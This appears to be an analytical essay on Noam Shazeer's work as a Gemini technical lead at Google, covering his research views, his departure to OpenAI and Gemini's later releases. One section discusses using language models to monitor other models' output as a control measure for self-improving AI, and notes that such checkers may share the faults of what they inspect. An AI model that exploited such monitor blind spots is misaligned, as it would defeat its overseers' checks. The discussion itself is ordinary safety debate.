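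The speaker who describes the division of work must be Kavukcuoglu, because he names the other three men and then turns to himself. He said that Dean focused on hardware and Shazeer on models. Vinyals had also worked on models but was now focusing on agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks. Kavukcuoglu said he looked after Gemini's overall direction, including how well it fitted Google's products.

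"Models" is a broad assignment, but press reports from June 2026 describe Shazeer's work more specifically as pre-training. *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting, says that he led the pre-training of a new generation of Gemini. 智东西's *突发！谷歌Gemini联席负责人，被OpenAI挖了* (2026) also lists The Information as a source, but says only that he took part. Pre-training would suit both his assignment and his earlier research. However, the two articles probably rely on the same report, and they disagree about how large his role was. Google does not appear to have said publicly who made the final decisions about a model's design, how many people reported to Shazeer, or which parts of any Gemini model he worked on himself.

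Kavukcuoglu seems to have had more say over people and chips. Google's 2023 report listed him as a program lead, an organisational role, and in June 2025 Google made him its chief AI architect. A 2025 profile in The Information, based on interviews with nine current and former colleagues, described him as the person Sergey Brin messaged to get chips for a team, hire a researcher or move an employee. In August 2026 The Information wrote that Kavukcuoglu, not Demis Hassabis, had been running DeepMind day to day, and that staff described Dean as less central to Gemini than before. Some writers count Kavukcuoglu as a fourth co-lead, so "co-lead" in the press does not always mean technical lead.

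### Choosing what goes into a model

Shazeer said more about the work itself in an interview he and Dean gave to Dwarkesh Patel, published in February 2025. Dean mentions in it that NeurIPS, a large AI conference held each December, took place "last week", so they recorded it about four months after Shazeer's return.

Shazeer described research on Gemini as a series of stages. A researcher tries an idea at small scale, ideally getting first results within a day. Promising ideas go through larger tests, and then the team has to combine them. Improvements that work separately fail to work together about half the time, he said. At the largest scale, repeating an experiment isn't practical, so "you just try to put a bunch of brilliant people in the room" and have them work out why the model is or isn't improving. Every researcher wants their own invention in the final model, but each addition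 makes the system slower and riskier.

At Google Brain, every researcher had one credit's worth of chips, and people could pool their credits. Gemini's managers mostly allocated chips from the top down. Shazeer thought the top-down system had reduced duplicated work and made people collaborate more, but had also given them a reason to insist that their projects were going well. He said a lead hears from hundreds of groups that all want more chips. He favoured a mixture of the two systems.

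These remarks are the closest thing to a first-hand job description, and they are mostly about judging other people's ideas. Dean similarly said that many researchers' ideas pass through successive tests before the team adds "a whole bunch of new and interesting things" to the final recipe. If Gemini is made this way, a technical lead could have a very large influence without being credited with any invention.

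"These days we do publish a little less of what we're doing," Shazeer said of Google, and Dean added that the company might never publish the techniques it considers most critical. So the absence of new papers by Shazeer on Gemini's design is weak evidence about whether he invented anything for it.

### Computation, hardware and model design

Shazeer expected much of the progress in the near future to come from letting a model do more computation before it answers. He argued from cost. One arithmetic operation costs about 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, and even a giant model needs no more than about 10¹² operations per token. That gives

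10¹² × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10⁻⁶ dollars per token

or a million tokens for a dollar. A paperback book costs about a dollar per 10,000 tokens, a hundred times as much. By his estimate a customer support agent costs 10,000 times as much as the model, and a software engineer at least a million times. Developers could therefore make each answer far more expensive, and smarter, and still undercut the alternatives.

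Shazeer told Patel that "we're working out the algorithms as we speak", but by "we" he meant well over 10,000 researchers, many of them at Google. Dean said that ten times the computation already gave better answers, though he wanted a bigger improvement for that much computation. Google released Gemini 2.5, which reasons before it answers, about three months after the interview. The interview shows that Shazeer was enthusiastic about this approach early in his time as a lead, but not that he developed it.

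He argued that the same people need to think about both chips and algorithms. His example was low-precision arithmetic, in which a chip stores each number in fewer bits. Algorithm designers will refuse it because it adds risk and irritation, so a chip designer who asks them what to build will hear that nobody wants it. Only someone who sees both sides will notice how much more work the chip could do for the same money. Dean, who worked on the hardware side, put the speedup at about threefold.

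Shazeer also explained that mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic, since only a small part of a batch of requests goes through each expert. He was correcting a common belief that they save time because a chip need not fetch the experts a token doesn't use. An efficient system handles a very large batch at once, and together the requests use all the experts, so the chips must fetch every expert and need enough memory for the whole model.

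Dean wanted future models to be less regular, with parts of very different sizes that separate teams could improve independently. Shazeer liked the idea, but pointed out that researchers learn most from comparing one complete training run with another, which favours starting from scratch. In the May 2026 conversation, the leads said that Gemini had still not moved to Dean's design because the existing one kept doing better in experiments.

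In May, according to The Transcript Desk, Shazeer said that people learn about a thousand times more efficiently than language models, since a person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime while a model trains on trillions. He had made a similar comparison to Patel, so the attribution to him is probably correct. Asked about personal projects, he reportedly answered that he was "just trying to make the model smarter".

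### Models that help to build their successors

Patel asked both men what would happen if AI systems improved their own successors so quickly that a mistake could not be corrected. Shazeer replied that developers need to take more care as the systems gain power. His main proposal was to have language models inspect the output of language models. He thought this would solve many control problems, because analysing text seems easier than generating it. He also saw a commercial reason to work on safety, since a company often cannot deploy what it cannot keep safe. He wanted to restrict users as little as possible while preventing anyone from creating "a million evil software engineers".

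Patel objected that AI systems would eventually write much of the code for the checkers as well, and asked what Dean and Shazeer would want to establish before Gemini 4 helped with AI research. Dean answered that a person would still decide which ideas went into the core code. Shazeer repeated that recognising something is easier than producing it. Neither named a test the model would have to pass. Shazeer's argument leaves Patel's objection mostly unanswered, because a checker that shares the faults of the model it inspects may miss them even if checking is generally easy.

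In the May 2026 transcript, Dean and Kavukcuoglu predict that within a year models will be improving parts of Gemini with guidance from researchers. The transcript records no comment from Shazeer on the safety of this.

### What Google's executives have said of him

Google's public statements about Shazeer are warm but give little detail. When he announced his departure, the company told Reuters that it was grateful for his "meaningful contributions to Google over the years", as Dey and Cai reported, but did not specify any. In the May conversation, Kavukcuoglu praised the group as a whole, calling having the four of them together one of the most important factors in Gemini's success.

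Dean has been more specific about Shazeer's much earlier work. He told Patel that he had tried every mangled search query he could think of on Shazeer's 2001 spelling corrector, and that it "just nailed it every time". The most specific statement from an executive about Shazeer's work on Gemini is Kavukcuoglu's remark that Shazeer focused on models.

Seven weeks after Shazeer's announcement, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis wrote to staff about changes in DeepMind's leadership (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Pichai credited Kavukcuoglu with leading work on two well-known DeepMind systems, and Dean with helping to build Google's search infrastructure and neural networks. Neither message mentions Shazeer, but this is weak evidence of a slight, since he had already gone to a competitor and the messages were about other people.

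### Whether his return revived Gemini

Dey and Cai write that Shazeer "has been credited as key figure" in Gemini closing the gap with ChatGPT, but they don't say who credited him. The case for crediting him rests mainly on timing. Google was behind when he came back, and in November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (2026), Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, writing for the chip and AI industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, called it arguably the best model in the world at the time.

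Part of the recovery came too early for Shazeer to have contributed much to it. When Patel interviewed the two leads, four months after Shazeer's return, Gemini 2.0 already led Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

Google's report on the next generation, Gemini 2.5, attributes its gains to steadier training, better data and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The report doesn't attribute these gains to individuals, but Shazeer may well have contributed to the steadier training, given his assignment and his long experience with unstable sparse models. Reinforcement learning mostly happens after pre-training, so his reported job gives less reason to credit him with that part.

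In 2025 The Information credited Kavukcuoglu with helping to oversee the "remarkable turnaround" that took Gemini from behind its rivals to the top of the rankings. This is compatible with the account that credits Shazeer, since one man could have improved the models while the other got the organisation to work. But a journalist writing about either man can easily present him as the cause of the turnaround.

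The timing argument also works against Shazeer. Gemini fell behind again in the first half of 2026, while he was still a technical lead, and the Pro version of Gemini 3.5 missed its planned June launch, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). If his presence explains the rise, it should also explain some of the fall. Kan and colleagues attributed the fall to a slow and bureaucratic culture, departures from the reinforcement learning teams, and Google's decision to sell so much of its computing power to competitors, and did not blame Shazeer or Dean. That explanation is plausible, but if other causes explain the fall, they may also explain some of the earlier rise.

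### The move to OpenAI

Shazeer announced on X on 17 June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. In the post, reproduced in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that it had been "a difficult decision to move on" and that he was proud of the team at Google and what they had built together. He gave no reason for leaving.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, welcomed Shazeer as lead for architecture research, according to 智东西. 龙 describes the job as exploring new designs for AI models while continuing to develop the transformer. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) also reports that Shazeer would research how to build models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After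 $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026).

Chen's welcome was more specific than Google's farewell. He said that Shazeer's work on transformers, mixtures of experts and efficient decoding had shaped modern AI. Shazeer had published his main papers on all three by 2021, so his new employer was also praising him for techniques he was known for before he led Gemini. Chen was not in a position to know about unpublished work at Google, so he would probably not have mentioned it.

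### Gemini after he left

Dean and Vinyals left Google on 5 August to found the company Discovery Loop with Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. All three technical leads had now announced their departures within seven weeks. Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind and of Gemini's development. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes former Google researcher Peter J. Liu, who wrote that "the Gemini leadership left" and expected more people to follow. Two days after the announcement, Kan and colleagues put Google's odds of catching up with the best models again at basically zero.

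Google announced its next flagship model less than eight weeks later, on 30 September, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Kavukcuoglu opened it to everyone with a second post on 13 October.

Argon appeared only 15 weeks after Shazeer announced his move, so its release doesn't show that Google did not need him. About five weeks after that announcement, Pichai told investors on Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that pre-training for Gemini 4 had started. He gave no start date, so the run may have begun before Shazeer left. The design almost certainly goes back further, because Dean had told Patel that the team settles on its algorithms and data mix before pre-training begins. Gemini 3 Pro came out ten months after its training data cutoff. If Gemini 4 took anything like as long, Shazeer was a technical lead for most of its development.

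According to The Decoder, Pichai also said that the next generation of leading models would require "much larger base models". A larger training run could explain much of any improvement in Gemini 4, whoever was in charge, and Shazeer could also have been among those who argued for it. Models that Google began designing after the summer of 2026 will be better evidence of how it manages without him, although Dean and Vinyals will also have been absent from that work.
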